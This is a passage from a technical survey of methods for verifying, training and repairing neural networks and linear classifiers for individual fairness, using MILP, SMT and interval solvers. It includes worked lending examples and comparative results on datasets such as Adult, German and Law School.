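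John and colleagues wrote verifiers for linear classifiers and for kernel classifiers, which score a person by how closely that person resembles stored training examples. That resemblance is a nonlinear function of the features, so the difference between two similar people's scores depends on where they are in the input space. Khedr and Shoukry describe these verifiers as sound but incomplete and see no clear way to turn the method into an exact verifier for neural networks.

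### One person at a time

In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) certified small networks by fixing one of the two people being compared. Their system, LCIFR, divides the model between two organisations. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's features into a list of numbers. A data consumer, such as a bank, trains a classifier on those lists. A regulator chooses the similarity rule.

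The certificate for a person x, whose encoder output is z, takes two steps:

1. The producer writes the encoder as a MILP, fixes x and lets a second person range over everyone similar to x. For each number in the list, the solver finds the largest possible difference between the two people. The largest of these differences is the radius r.
2. The consumer proves that the classifier gives one class to every list whose entries all lie within r of those in z.

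Everyone similar to x falls within a distance r of z, so they all get the same class as x. The bank needs only z and r, not the person's original features or the similarity rule.

In the main experiments the encoder has at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons and outputs 20 numbers. The classifier is a logistic regression, which is a linear score followed by a sigmoid, so the second step needs only simple arithmetic. If every entry moves by at most r, the score moves by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights. With r = 0.1 and absolute weights that add up to 8, an applicant whose score is 1.2 above the cut-off gets a certificate, because the scores of similar people differ from hers by at most 0.8. An applicant only 0.5 above the cut-off does not get one, even though the model may treat her fairly. The box around z includes points where all 20 entries move by the full radius in the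 worst direction at once, and perhaps no similar person is encoded at such a point. The certification rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of people whom the model treats fairly.

Because the encoder step is a MILP, the similarity rule can contain "or". Under one rule for the Adult data, two people under 37 are similar if their ages differ by less than 2.63 years, and two people over 37 are similar if their ages differ by less than 5.26 years. A binary variable for each case indicates which one applies. Another rule, for the Law School data, compares students of different racial groups by their rank within their own group. A Mahalanobis distance could not express either rule, because it treats a given difference the same way regardless of where in the data it occurs.

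The table shows the share of people in the test data who received a certificate. Under the similarity rule used, numerical features may differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years of age on Adult, and chosen categorical attributes such as sex or race may differ freely. Health is a dataset of insurance claims used to predict mortality.

| Dataset | Ordinary encoder | Encoder trained for fairness |
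|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| Compas | 30.9% | 75.6% |
| Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% |
| German | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% |

When only the categorical attributes may differ, the fair encoders reached 100% on Adult, Compas, Crime and German. Checks took an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person, depending on the dataset.

A high rate can also come from a classifier that no longer distinguishes between people. In the German test data, 71% of applicants are good risks, and the model with the 95.5% rate is right 70.0% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good risks and on bad ones, is 49.8%. A model that gives everyone the same answer would score 50%, so the certificates are correct but of little use. The Adult model is more convincing because its balanced accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 70.8%.

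Ruoss and colleagues also tried an encoder with 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs on Adult. The exact solver certified 92.6% of people in 31.9 seconds each, and a linear relaxation without binary variables certified 91.4% in 1.13 seconds each. Checking all 15,060 people in the test set would take about five and a half days with the exact solver and under five hours with the relaxation. Either method is fast enough for a lender to check a single new applicant, and the lender would have to run one of them, because the certification rate on past applicants doesn't establish whether a new applicant can be certified.

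### All pairs, with a time limit

Benussi and colleagues treat both people in a compared pair as variables and bound the largest gap between their scores over the whole input space. They trained blind networks with one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 units and limited the solver to 180 seconds per certificate. They varied ε from 0.01 to 0.25 and used both a Mahalanobis distance and separate tolerances for each feature. The certified bound δ\* rose with ε, and at ε = 0.25 it was above 0.5 for every network.

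They conclude that people whose outputs are this far apart would get different classes at a cut-off of 0.5. An upper bound does not show this, because an unfinished search or a pair in a corner of the similarity box may have raised it. Only an actual pair of similar people with an output gap above 0.5 would prove it.

Deeper networks tended to have a lower δ\*. This surprised the researchers, since work on robustness usually finds larger models more fragile. They suggest that a deeper network's output depends less on any single feature and more on combinations of features. The time limit probably doesn't explain the trend, because deeper networks produce programs that are harder to solve, and an unfinished search makes δ\* higher.

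In a separate test at ε = 0.2, the solver ran for longer on five architectures per dataset. δ\* improved mostly in the first 200 seconds and then levelled off. This may mean that the solver had nearly reached the program's optimum, or that the search had become too slow to make visible progress.

The largest networks in the paper have two hidden layers of 2,048 units each and predict crime rates. The solver still returned informative bounds after three minutes, but δ\* increased with network size, which Benussi and colleagues attribute mainly to the time limit. The two copies of the largest network contain 8,192 ReLU units. A solver can explore only a small part of the search tree in three minutes, so the bound probably stays close to the one from the first relaxation. Such a bound can certify a generous tolerance, but if a regulator set a strict one, the solver probably could not determine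 whether the network met it.

### Partitions without counterexamples

Khedr and Shoukry check whether any two similar people get different classes. They run an existing verifier, PeregriNN, on the product network. PeregriNN replaces every ReLU with its triangle relaxation and solves the resulting linear program. If the constraints have no solution, there is no counterexample. If they have a solution that is not a real counterexample, the verifier branches on the "on" and "off" phases of one ReLU and solves again. Given enough time, this search always finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, so the method is both sound and complete.

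The verifier runs once for every combination of categorical values. Each combination defines a partition, such as all married people who work in sales for a private company, with their ages and working hours left free. The number of partitions grows exponentially with the number of categorical features. Ten features with five values each would give almost ten million. Khedr and Shoukry acknowledge that this can become a bottleneck. Their percentages for the German data are all multiples of 1/81, which suggests that they had only 81 partitions to check.

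Khedr and Shoukry measure global fairness as the percentage of partitions that contain no counterexample. The next table compares this percentage with local fairness near the training data, for networks trained on Adult with a loss that rewards local fairness. Similar people may differ in each numerical feature, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to the tolerance shown. The first row appears only in the earlier version of their paper.

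| Tolerance | Global: partitions without counterexamples | Local: fairness near training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.56% | 89.25% |
| 0.03 | 65.98% | 100.00% |
| 0.05 | 6.40% | 81.42% |
| 0.07 | 57.39% | 100.00% |
| 0.10 | 66.35% | 99.95% |

According to the earlier version's text, the first four rows have full local fairness, but the figures show it only at 0.03 and 0.07. Each row also describes a different network. For a single network, a wider tolerance could only add counterexamples, so the percentages would never rise from one row to the next.

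The local score concerns the surroundings of training points and the global score counts partitions, so the 34-point gap between them at a tolerance of 0.03 has no direct meaning. The row does show that a network can have no unfair pair near any training point even though about a third of its partitions contain at least one, so an auditor who checked only near training points would have passed it.

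Much of the "unfairness" in the global column may be ordinary use of relevant information, because these rules allow numerical features to vary. Short steps in these features connect any two people in a partition, so a partition has no counterexamples only if everyone in it gets the same class. It fails if the network's decision depends on age or working hours anywhere within it.

A score of 100% means that numerical features don't affect the network's predictions. Khedr and Shoukry reach that score on Adult by training with a global fairness loss, and the network is still 82.34% accurate. Its predictions are positive for 17.4% of people, so they do vary, but only with categorical features such as occupation. Someone who works 20 hours a week and someone who works 60 must get the same prediction if their categories match, which few lenders would accept as the meaning of fairness.

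Attribute-flip fairness avoids this problem because it holds the numerical features fixed. Ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons (30 for German) had no counterexample to it in 1.77% of partitions on Adult, 14.81% on German, 34.16% on Law School and 47.22% on Compas. In more than 98% of the Adult partitions, the verifier found someone whose predicted income class changes with a sensitive attribute. The score doesn't measure how many such people there are, since one is enough to fail a partition. It also weights every partition equally, including combinations of categories that hardly anyone has.

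The same Adult network passes in 6.40% of partitions when numerical features may also vary, which is more than under the narrower rule. A rule that covers more pairs cannot have fewer counterexamples, so the two percentages probably come from different sensitive attributes or different partitions.

### Exact logic on real networks

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, tested 25 networks that other people had built, taken from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share models, and from three earlier studies. Their tool uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. The formula describes a violation of attribute-flip fairness, so a solution is a counterexample and a proof that none exists is a certificate.

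The solver alone could not determine within days whether a network was fair. Fairify therefore divides the input space into smaller regions, where many neurons are always off. It finds some of these neurons with interval arithmetic and others by querying the solver about each neuron separately. Removing them shrinks the formula without changing any output in that region. Certifying the whole network requires a proof for every region, and a counterexample in any region proves the network unfair.

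If the formula is still too large, Fairify can also remove neurons that were almost always off in simulated runs. This may change the network's decisions, so the proof applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that a developer could deploy the reduced network instead, so that the guarantee covers the model in use.

A developer can also check fairness for only part of the population. One example in the paper covers people with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week in sales. The network may be certifiable for such a group even when it fails elsewhere, and any counterexamples found within the group give developers specific failures to repair.

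With these reductions, Fairify settles most queries within an hour. Zhang and Sun report that 19 of the 25 networks had a counterexample, 6 remained undecided and none received a certificate. The test only makes sense for networks that take the sensitive attribute as an input, since a version without that input would pass by construction. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to ignore the attribute, so it is not surprising that so many failed.

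### Trading exactness for speed

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) replaces the solver with interval calculations. Given a region of the input space, it computes two ranges for the network's output, for example one for all the men in the region and one for all the women. Where it can, it carries the bounds through the network as formulas in the input features, which preserves some relations between neurons that plain interval arithmetic loses.

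If both ranges lie on the same side of the cut-off, every matched pair in the region gets the same class. If they lie on opposite sides, every pair gets different classes. Otherwise FairQuant splits the region along a feature with a strong effect on the output and tries again on each part. Once a part has been through a set number of splits, the tool samples people from it and stops splitting if it finds a counterexample.

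A small hiring network in the paper shows how this works. Each applicant has an interview score from 1 to 5 and zero to five whole years of experience, so there are 30 pairs of a man and a woman with the same record. The ranges for the whole population are too wide to decide anything. After splitting on the interview score, the tool certifies everyone with a 4 or a 5, which is 12 pairs, or 40%. Another split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, raising the certified share to 60%. The remaining pairs include a real counterexample, in which the man and woman both have a score of 1 and three years of experience, but the network accepts the woman and rejects the man.

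The result is a guaranteed minimum share of people whom the network treats fairly, which is more informative than a verdict of "unfair" on the whole network. This share counts every possible person equally, however rare. A certified share of 60% would be misleading if most real applicants came from the uncertified 40%.

In tests on Adult, German, Compas and a bank marketing dataset, FairQuant often finished within seconds. Fairify often reached its 30-minute limit after certifying none or only a tiny fraction of the input space, and it could certify only networks of up to about 100 neurons. Kim and colleagues also ran α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, on a merged network with one copy for each group. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at certifying fairness.

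Fairify's and FairQuant's verdicts are not directly comparable. Fairify labels a network unfair if it finds one counterexample. FairQuant labels a region "falsified" only if every pair in it is treated differently, and it labels a network with a single unfair pair "undecided". FairQuant's speed shows that bounds and well-chosen splits can decide fairness for most of an input space without encoding every neuron exactly.

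### Back to mixed-integer programs

Akash and colleagues returned to exact encodings in 2025 with HyFair, which replaces Fairify's SMT solver with a MILP solver. They compared the two tools on 20 of Fairify's networks, trained on Adult and the bank marketing data, with a solver limit of 100 seconds. HyFair found more counterexamples on 17 of the 20. On one Adult network, it found its first in half a second on average, compared with 81.5 seconds for Fairify. On five networks, only HyFair found any. Fairify's counterexamples tended to cluster in one region, while the MILP solver's came from different parts of the input space.

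These networks have between 10 and 318 neurons. The comparison shows that a MILP solver searches small networks faster, but because the networks come from a 2022 collection, it does not test how large a network such a solver could certify. In 2022, Benussi and colleagues bounded networks more than ten times larger, though their results were looser. Scaling remains difficult even with faster solvers. Zhang and Sun describe fairness verifiers as computationally demanding and hard to scale to complex networks, and in 2026 Vidal and Ferry called scalability an important challenge for combinatorial methods generally.

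HyFair's positive verdicts are less reliable than its counterexamples. Akash and colleagues say they certified two of the bank marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, but their results also list counterexamples that Fairify found in both, an average of 8.4 per run for BM7. A different tolerance cannot explain the conflict for BM7. The first counterexample for that network spreads one person's possible scores over an average of four bands, each 0.05 wide. Scores in the first and last of four bands differ by at least 0.10, twice HyFair's tolerance. HyFair's solver may have run out of time, in which case finding no counterexample proves nothing. Another possible cause is the printed objective, which can miss a reversed decision.

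HyFair also measures how unfairly a network treats a person, which a single pair cannot show. It keeps the person's non-sensitive attributes fixed, tries different combinations of the sensitive ones, and counts how many of 20 bands between 0 and 1 the scores fall into. On one Adult network with 90 combinations, the worst case found covered 19 bands, so changing only the sensitive attributes could move that person's predicted chance of a high income across almost the whole range.

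Proving that no one's scores fall into more than k bands would require k + 1 copies of the network in one program, which quickly becomes too large to solve. HyFair therefore uses the solver to find an unfair pair and then searches at random from there for four hours, accepting some worse candidates so that it does not get stuck. On the same Adult network it found 2,245 counterexamples, of which only about four reached 19 bands. The highest number of bands it finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so the search can reveal severe discrimination but cannot certify that a network is free of it.

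## Calling the solver during training and at prediction time

A verifier can show that a network is unfair by finding a counterexample, but it doesn't repair the network. A developer can add a fairness penalty to gradient training, but the penalty needs examples of unfairly treated pairs, and a gradient search can miss the worst ones. Benussi and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues therefore use a MILP solver to find these pairs. Given one person, the solver finds the similar person whom the current network treats most differently, while gradient descent still sets the weights.

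### Solving for the worst similar person

Benussi and colleagues train a network f on people with features xᵢ and known outcomes yᵢ. The loss for each person is

λ·L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (1 − λ)·|f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ\*)|,

where L is the ordinary prediction error and xᵢ\* is the person within distance ε of xᵢ whose score differs most from f(xᵢ). The constant λ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. With λ = 1 this is ordinary training. With λ = 0 a network could reach zero loss by giving everyone the same score.

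Training processes the data in small batches. For each batch, the algorithm

1. runs the network on the people in the batch to get their scores;
2. writes the current network as a MILP with two people in it;
3. fixes one of the two to xᵢ and solves for xᵢ\*, once for each person in the batch;
4. runs the network on every xᵢ\* and computes the loss;
5. takes a gradient step and discards the programs, because the weights have changed.

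Each program fixes one person, which makes it much easier to solve than the program for a global certificate, but a full pass over the training part of Adult would require solving about 36,000 of them. Benussi and colleagues solved them one after another, and training took about three hours on average. The programs within a batch are independent, so solving them in parallel would be faster.

In the experiments, λ is 1 for the first half of the training epochs, so the network first learns to predict, and 0.5 for the second half, which gives accuracy and fairness equal weight. The printed algorithm solves the mixed-integer programs throughout training, but an implementation could skip them in the first half, when the fairness term has zero weight.

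The solver may overstate the worst case under a Mahalanobis distance, because the program replaces that distance with a box that also admits people who are too far from xᵢ. The loss may then penalise a score gap between two people whom the metric does not count as similar.

Training can also miss unfairness entirely, as the one-neuron model from the encoding example shows. The model scores applicants at max(0, r + 0.4s − 0.6), where r is a repayment record and s is 1 for members of a favoured group and 0 for everyone else. Applicants are similar if their records differ by at most 0.1. Suppose the training data contain one applicant, with r = 0.5 and s = 0. She scores 0, and the solver returns a similar applicant with r = 0.6 and s = 1, who scores 0.4. With λ = 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and the accuracy term left out, one gradient step changes the model to max(0, 0.97r + 0.35s − 0.65) and reduces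 the gap between their scores from 0.4 to 0.282.

After four steps the model is max(0, 0.88r + 0.2s − 0.8). Everyone similar to the training applicant now scores 0, so the penalty is zero and training makes no further corrections. But an applicant with r = 1 and s = 1 scores 0.28, while a similar one with r = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0. The steps only halved the group bonus, and the penalty fell to zero partly because they lowered everybody's score.

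A network trained this way therefore still needs a global certificate, in which both people's features can vary. Benussi and colleagues compute one after training, and at ε = 0.2 the certified bound δ\* averaged 0.006 on Adult, 0.008 on Credit and 0.002 on German. Their training is not guaranteed to beat SenSR, which looks for unfair pairs by gradient steps, although they write that it is for every ε up to the 0.2 used in training. Gradient descent may stop short of the lowest loss, and pairs far from the training data never enter the loss, so the evidence that these networks are fair comes from the certificates.

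### Retraining on counterexamples

FETA, a tool by Mohammadi and colleagues, targets attribute-flip fairness and starts from an already trained network. For a person in the training data, the solver searches for combinations of sensitive attributes that reverse the decision and returns the one that changes the score most. The algorithm then adds a copy of the person with those attributes to the batch, labeled with the real person's recorded outcome.

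Suppose a young single woman repaid her loan and the network approves her, but it would refuse an older married man with the same finances. FETA adds the man to the training batch with the label "repaid", and the next gradient step raises his score. The loss used by Benussi and colleagues would only pull the two scores together, whether high or low. FETA's method protects accuracy better, but it relies on the recorded outcome. If a woman's low salary reflects discrimination, FETA also gives that salary to her hypothetical male counterpart.

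The solver repeats the search for every batch, so counterexamples that training has already fixed do not stay in the training data. To limit computing time, Mohammadi and colleagues search around everyone in the German data but only around a random sample of 2% of Law School and 1% of IPUMS Adult. IPUMS Adult is a newer reconstruction of the Adult data with 49,000 people, used here to predict whether someone earns more than $30,000. One percent of its training set is about 350 people. The algorithm draws a new sample on each of 50 passes, so it could reach about 40% of the training set.

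The networks have three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The table gives averages over five runs and shows how many people in the test data have a counterexample.

| Dataset | With a counterexample, before | After retraining | Accuracy, before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 29.80% | 17.70% | 76.70% | 75.70% |
| IPUMS Adult | 89.40% | 15.34% | 81.57% | 80.03% |
| Law School | 41.18% | 7.64% | 82.72% | 84.99% |

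To save time, Mohammadi and colleagues used only 1% of the IPUMS Adult test data, about 100 people per run. The fall from 89% to 15% is far too large to be sampling error, though the exact figure is uncertain. Results on the German dataset improved least, even though the solver searched around everyone in its training data.

Retraining does not guarantee individual fairness. After retraining, about one person in seven in the IPUMS Adult test data would still get a different decision if their sensitive attributes were different, and a person outside the test data might too.

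### A majority vote over the sensitive attributes

FETA's other method corrects the network's decisions as people apply, without changing the network. Let n be an applicant's non-sensitive attributes and g(n, s) the network's decision when the sensitive attributes are s. The corrected decision is positive if g(n, s) is positive for at least half of all possible combinations s, and negative otherwise. The Law School data has three categories of race and two of sex, so a student's corrected decision is positive if the network's decision is positive for at least three of the six combinations.

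Two people who differ only in sensitive attributes have the same n, so the same combinations vote in both cases and both people get the same decision. This proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for any classifier and any applicant. A bank could apply it to a model bought from another company without seeing the training data.

The corrected decision depends only on n, so it is in effect a blind model, built from a network that was given the sensitive attributes. Features that stand in for those attributes can therefore still influence every vote.

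IPUMS Adult has far more combinations: 212,380, from ages 17 to 90, seven marital statuses, five categories of race, 41 countries of birth and two sexes. Instead of trying each one, FETA uses the solver to find combinations whose decision is the opposite of the applicant's own. Each time the solver finds one, FETA adds a constraint that the next combination must differ from it in at least one attribute. FETA reverses the decision if the solver finds half of all combinations, and keeps it if the solver runs out before then.

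The printed algorithm goes wrong when the vote is exactly tied. Suppose the network predicts that a law student will pass the bar exam under three of the six combinations and fail under the other three. If a student is in the "pass" group, half of the combinations give the opposite prediction, so the algorithm changes her prediction to "fail". The same rule changes the prediction for a student with the same record in the "fail" group to "pass", so the two students still get different predictions. The definition avoids this by resolving ties in favour of the positive decision, so an implementation should keep a positive decision when exactly half of the combinations oppose it.

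Another weakness is that the votes are weighted equally. Most people in IPUMS Adult were born in the United States, but only one vote in 41 represents someone born there. A 17-year-old widow counts as much as a married woman of 40. The network was trained on few examples of many of these combinations of attributes, yet their votes together can decide the outcome.

### What the vote costs

The vote lowers accuracy and takes time, but much less of both after retraining.

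| Dataset | Accuracy of the vote, original network | Retrained network | Time per person, original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.20% | 75.30% | 0.45 s | 0.39 s |
| IPUMS Adult | 73.23% | 79.46% | 119.64 s | 10.20 s |
| Law School | 74.36% | 84.14% | 0.39 s | 0.30 s |

Mohammadi and colleagues give the times in seconds without saying what they cover, but they must be per person. Each Law School test set has about 17,000 people, so if 0.39 seconds covered all of them, each person would take about 20 microseconds, which is too short to solve a MILP. In a separate timing test on IPUMS Adult, the average is 9.15 seconds and the total is 83,905 seconds, which is consistent with about 9,170 people. At the rates in the table, a lender with 10,000 applicants would need two weeks of computing on one machine with the original network and 28 hours with the retrained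 one.

Retraining helps because it leaves fewer predictions for the vote to reverse. On the original Law School network, the vote reversed 17.53% of predictions and lowered accuracy by 8.36 points. Since each prediction is yes or no, about 13 people in 100 lost a correct prediction and between four and five gained one. The resulting accuracy was only slightly better than the 72.98% achieved by giving every student the same answer. After retraining, the vote reversed about 5% of predictions and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

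The vote probably doesn't need a solver. In the timing test, trying every combination took 71.5 seconds per person, or about a third of a millisecond per combination. That is slow for such a small network, which needs some 2,200 multiplications for one prediction. All 212,380 combinations need fewer than half a billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor should manage in about a second if it handles the combinations in large batches. On Law School, six ordinary predictions are enough. *CAFP* (2026) describes a similar correction that queries the model twice per person, once with each value of a protected attribute, and averages the two predictions. A solver becomes worthwhile when there are too many combinations to list, for instance with many more sensitive attributes.

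Listing combinations also works only because attribute-flip fairness keeps the other features fixed. If the similarity metric lets income or savings vary, no finite list covers every combination. The methods in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) correct predictions without a solver and scale to large datasets, but they enforce only a local form of individual fairness.

### Repairs that end in a proof

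Later methods change the weights of a trained network and try to finish with a certificate, so that predictions afterwards need no extra computation. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a repair set, a list of people whom the network treats unfairly. For each person, it uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for every neuron in the last hidden layer, and these ranges are valid for all similar people. Gradient descent then adjusts the earlier layers to narrow the ranges while keeping the predictions accurate.

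Narrower ranges do not prove fairness, so a MILP completes the repair. It finds the smallest change to the final layer's weights that gives everyone similar to a person in the repair set the same class as that person. A binary variable for each person in the set determines the class. The MILP replaces the plain ranges with tighter bounds that are linear in the input features. In a two-neuron example from the paper, this reduces the weight change needed by about a quarter.

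The proof covers people similar to someone in the repair set. For everyone else, Ma and colleagues measured an average drop in unfairness of 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% across the input space. The best competing repair method achieved 71.44% and 72.67%.

Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues aim for a global certificate in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (2025). Their tool, FaVeR, combines a logic solver with a convex optimiser to search the whole input space for a counterexample. It then finds the neurons whose outputs differ most between the two people in the counterexample and lowers those neurons' weights, starting from the last layer. It undoes any change that reduces accuracy too much. FaVeR repeats the search and adjustment until the solver proves that no counterexample remains or the tool reaches its round limit.

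Fayyazi and colleagues report that this worked on every unfair network they tried, which had 10 to 900 neurons. It usually took no more than a minute and lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points. On the German dataset, however, the repaired networks may be approving everyone. All four ended with exactly 69.33% accuracy, and no two similar people in the samples got different predictions. A network that approved everyone would produce the same figures, because about 70% of people in the dataset are good credit risks. The paper also reports that one Adult network gave different predictions for 1.67% of sampled similar pairs, even though the solver had certified it as fair. Either the sampling used a looser definition of similarity or the certificate is wrong.

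### Guarantees and when the cost falls

| Method | Guarantee | People covered | When the solver runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Benussi and colleagues | None from training; a separate certificate bounds the score gap by δ\* | All similar pairs, once certified | Throughout the fair half of training, then once to certify |
| Retraining, Mohammadi and colleagues | None | No one | During retraining |
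| Majority vote, Mohammadi and colleagues | Same decision for any sensitive attributes, if ties follow a fixed rule | Every possible applicant | At every prediction |
| Repair, Ma and colleagues | Same class for similar people | Everyone similar to a person in the repair set | Once, after the gradient steps |
| Repair, Fayyazi and colleagues | Same class for similar people | All similar pairs, if the last search finds no counterexample | In every round of the repair |

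## Letting the solver choose the classifier's parameters

When a solver only supplies unfairly treated pairs, gradient descent still sets the weights, and it may settle on a classifier that is less accurate than another equally fair one. A mixed-integer program can instead choose the weights itself. The solver then searches over weights while holding the people in the training data constant, whereas in certification it searches over people while holding the weights constant. If the search finishes, it proves that no classifier of the same type meets the fairness constraints with fewer errors on the training data. A lender could then show that the remaining errors come from the fairness rule and the type of model rather than from poor training.

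### A linear classifier as one program

For example, a linear classifier might approve a person with features x if the weighted sum w·x is above a cut-off t, where each of the d features runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying the weights and t by the same positive number changes no decision, so the weights can stay between −1 and 1, and t between −d and d.

For each of the N people in the training data, a binary variable pᵢ is 1 if the classifier approves person i and 0 if it refuses. The error variable eᵢ equals 1 − pᵢ for someone who repaid a loan and pᵢ for someone who defaulted. The program is

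minimise e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N subject to

w·xᵢ − t ≥ m − (M + m)(1 − pᵢ) for every person i,

w·xᵢ − t ≤ −m + (M + m)pᵢ for every person i,

pᵢ = pⱼ for every similar pair i and j.

Here m is a small positive margin, and M = 2d is the furthest w·x can be from t. If pᵢ = 1, the first inequality requires the person's score to be at least m above the cut-off, and the second always holds. If pᵢ = 0, the second requires the score to be at least m below the cut-off, and the first always holds. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same constraints, but with a margin on only one side.

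Programs that only count errors need just one inequality per person, but programs that enforce fairness need both. With only one, the solver could record a correctly classified person as an error, so that her pᵢ matched a similar person's even though the classifier treats the two differently.

When two similar people have different recorded outcomes, the fairness constraints force the classifier to approve both or refuse both, so it makes exactly one error on the pair.

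The program's relaxation is very weak. Suppose every weight and t are zero, so everyone gets the same score. If pᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities let it come within m/(M + m) of the recorded outcome. With 40 features, m = 0.01 and no fairness constraints, the relaxed errors of 1,000 people add up to only 0.125. The solver therefore starts with a lower bound near zero and must fix many binary variables before that bound is useful. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, note that the strength of the relaxation often predicts a program's difficulty better than its number of variables.

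They also describe the need for at least one binary variable per person as a major bottleneck in training fair models this way. The training program therefore grows with the dataset, unlike a certificate for a network, which needs binary variables for its neurons regardless of how many people are in the data. Exact methods have solved much larger problems where the binary variables represent features instead of people. In sparse linear regression, where each binary variable decides whether the model may use a feature, Justin and colleagues describe exact methods going from dozens of features to hundreds of thousands within a decade.

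### Adding pairs only when they matter

The 1,000 people in the German data form 499,500 pairs, and the 45,222 in Adult form about 1.02 billion. Only similar pairs need a constraint, but a large ε could still leave hundreds of millions of them. Comparing fewer people reduces the number. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) uses a sparse graph that links similar people within a subsample of the training data, with one constraint per link.

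Another way is to leave the pair constraints out at first and add them only when a candidate classifier breaks them. These are called lazy constraints. Each time the solver finds a candidate, a separate routine checks the similar pairs using only simple arithmetic. If the candidate treats a pair differently, the routine adds that pair's constraint and the search continues. If it finds no such pair, the candidate satisfies the full program. The proof of optimality also holds for the full program, because leaving constraints out can only lower the smallest achievable error. According to Justin and colleagues, adding constraints inside a single search tree can be orders of magnitude faster than solving the program from scratch after each addition.

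When similar people must receive equal decisions, N people need at most N − 1 added constraints, because each new constraint joins two clusters of people who must share a decision. The German dataset therefore needs at most 999 of its 499,500 constraints, and Adult needs at most 45,221 of about one billion. This limit doesn't apply when similar people's scores may differ within a tolerance, because small differences can add up along a chain of similar people.

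Němeček and colleagues show how effective lazy constraints can be, although their fairness notion concerns groups, not individuals. For every group defined by a combination of protected attributes, such as white women over 60, they compare the group's false positive rate with the overall rate. The difference, weighted by the group's share of the data, must be at most 0.01, or 0.005 on one dataset.

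One of their five American census datasets has 56 million such groups, but no classifier they trained needed more than 47 group constraints. They trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people, with a four-hour limit per classifier. Finding the most unfair group is a separate mixed-integer program that is much easier to solve. On samples of 50,000 people, the solver found that group and proved that no other was worse. Ten minutes were enough to identify the same groups. This program needs a binary variable for each value of a protected attribute, but none for each person.

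### Fair on the training data or fair everywhere

The trained classifiers met the group limit almost exactly on the training data but often exceeded it on new data, usually by less than half its value. Constraints on training pairs can also fail on new data, and a single new pair that violates the constraint is enough to break individual fairness.

Suppose two people count as similar if their repayment records differ by at most 0.1. The training data contain four people with records of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and only the last two repaid. A cut-off of 0.45 makes no errors and treats both similar pairs equally, so the solver can return it with a proof that it is optimal. But two new applicants with records of 0.42 and 0.48 would get different decisions, although they are similar.

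Adding people with records of 0.4 and 0.5 would link everyone in a chain of similar pairs, so the classifier would have to approve all of them or none. Constraints that require equal decisions are therefore easiest to satisfy, but also guarantee least, where the data are sparse.

A tolerance on the score avoids this, and for a linear score a guarantee over the whole input space is then surprisingly cheap. Let the similarity metric be a weighted maximum difference,

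d(x′, x″) = maxᵢ θᵢ|x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ|,

with θᵢ = 0 for any feature that the metric ignores, such as sex. Similar people can then differ by at most ε/θᵢ in a feature with θᵢ > 0, and by the whole range Rᵢ in an ignored one. The score gap of a linear classifier is at most the sum of |wᵢ| times the largest difference allowed in each feature. If the features vary independently, one pair can reach all these limits at once, so the score is ε-δ individually fair over the whole input space exactly when

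ε·Σ |wᵢ|/θᵢ + Σ |wᵢ|Rᵢ ≤ δ,

where the first sum covers the features with θᵢ > 0 and the second covers the ignored ones. If ε/θᵢ is larger than a feature's range, the range replaces it.

This condition needs no binary variables, because each |wᵢ| takes only one extra variable and two linear inequalities. With Adult's 40 features, 81 inequalities cover every pair of possible applicants. Listing the training pairs instead could take a billion entries and would cover only the people in the dataset. When several yes/no features encode one category, such as marital status, only one of them can be 1, so the condition is stricter than necessary but still valid.

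The tolerance δ is meaningful only if the scale of the score is fixed. The earlier loan rule, with weights of 2 on income and 0.3 on sex, had a largest gap of 0.4. Dividing both weights and the cut-off by ten reduces the gap to 0.04 without changing any decisions, so a solver that minimizes only the number of errors could meet any δ by shrinking the weights and cut-off together.

The margin m prevents this if 2m exceeds δ. Approved and refused people in the training data are at least 2m apart in score, so no similar pair among them can get different decisions, and the constraints pᵢ = pⱼ are redundant. With a smaller margin, the program still limits score gaps everywhere, but similar people on either side of the cut-off may get different decisions.

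Logistic regression fixes the scale differently, because its loss depends on the probability it computes from the score. Its training problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, and it stays convex when the fairness condition is added, so ordinary continuous methods can find the best fair model. For a linear score under this metric, the binary variables are therefore needed only to minimise the exact number of errors, not to guarantee fairness.

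### Decision trees and rule sets

A decision tree puts each person through a series of tests, such as whether their income is above $30,000, until they reach a leaf that gives the decision. In a mixed-integer program that trains the tree, binary variables choose the feature for each test and record which leaf each person reaches. With eight leaves and 5,000 people, the program needs 40,000 variables just to record the leaves.

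Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, used a mixed-integer program to train decision trees with a fairness measure close to individual fairness. For each person in the data, they find the people with the most similar non-sensitive features, then compare how often each decision is made for all these neighbours and for the neighbours from each protected group. The differences are summed into a discrimination index, and the program minimises the error rate plus λ times this index.

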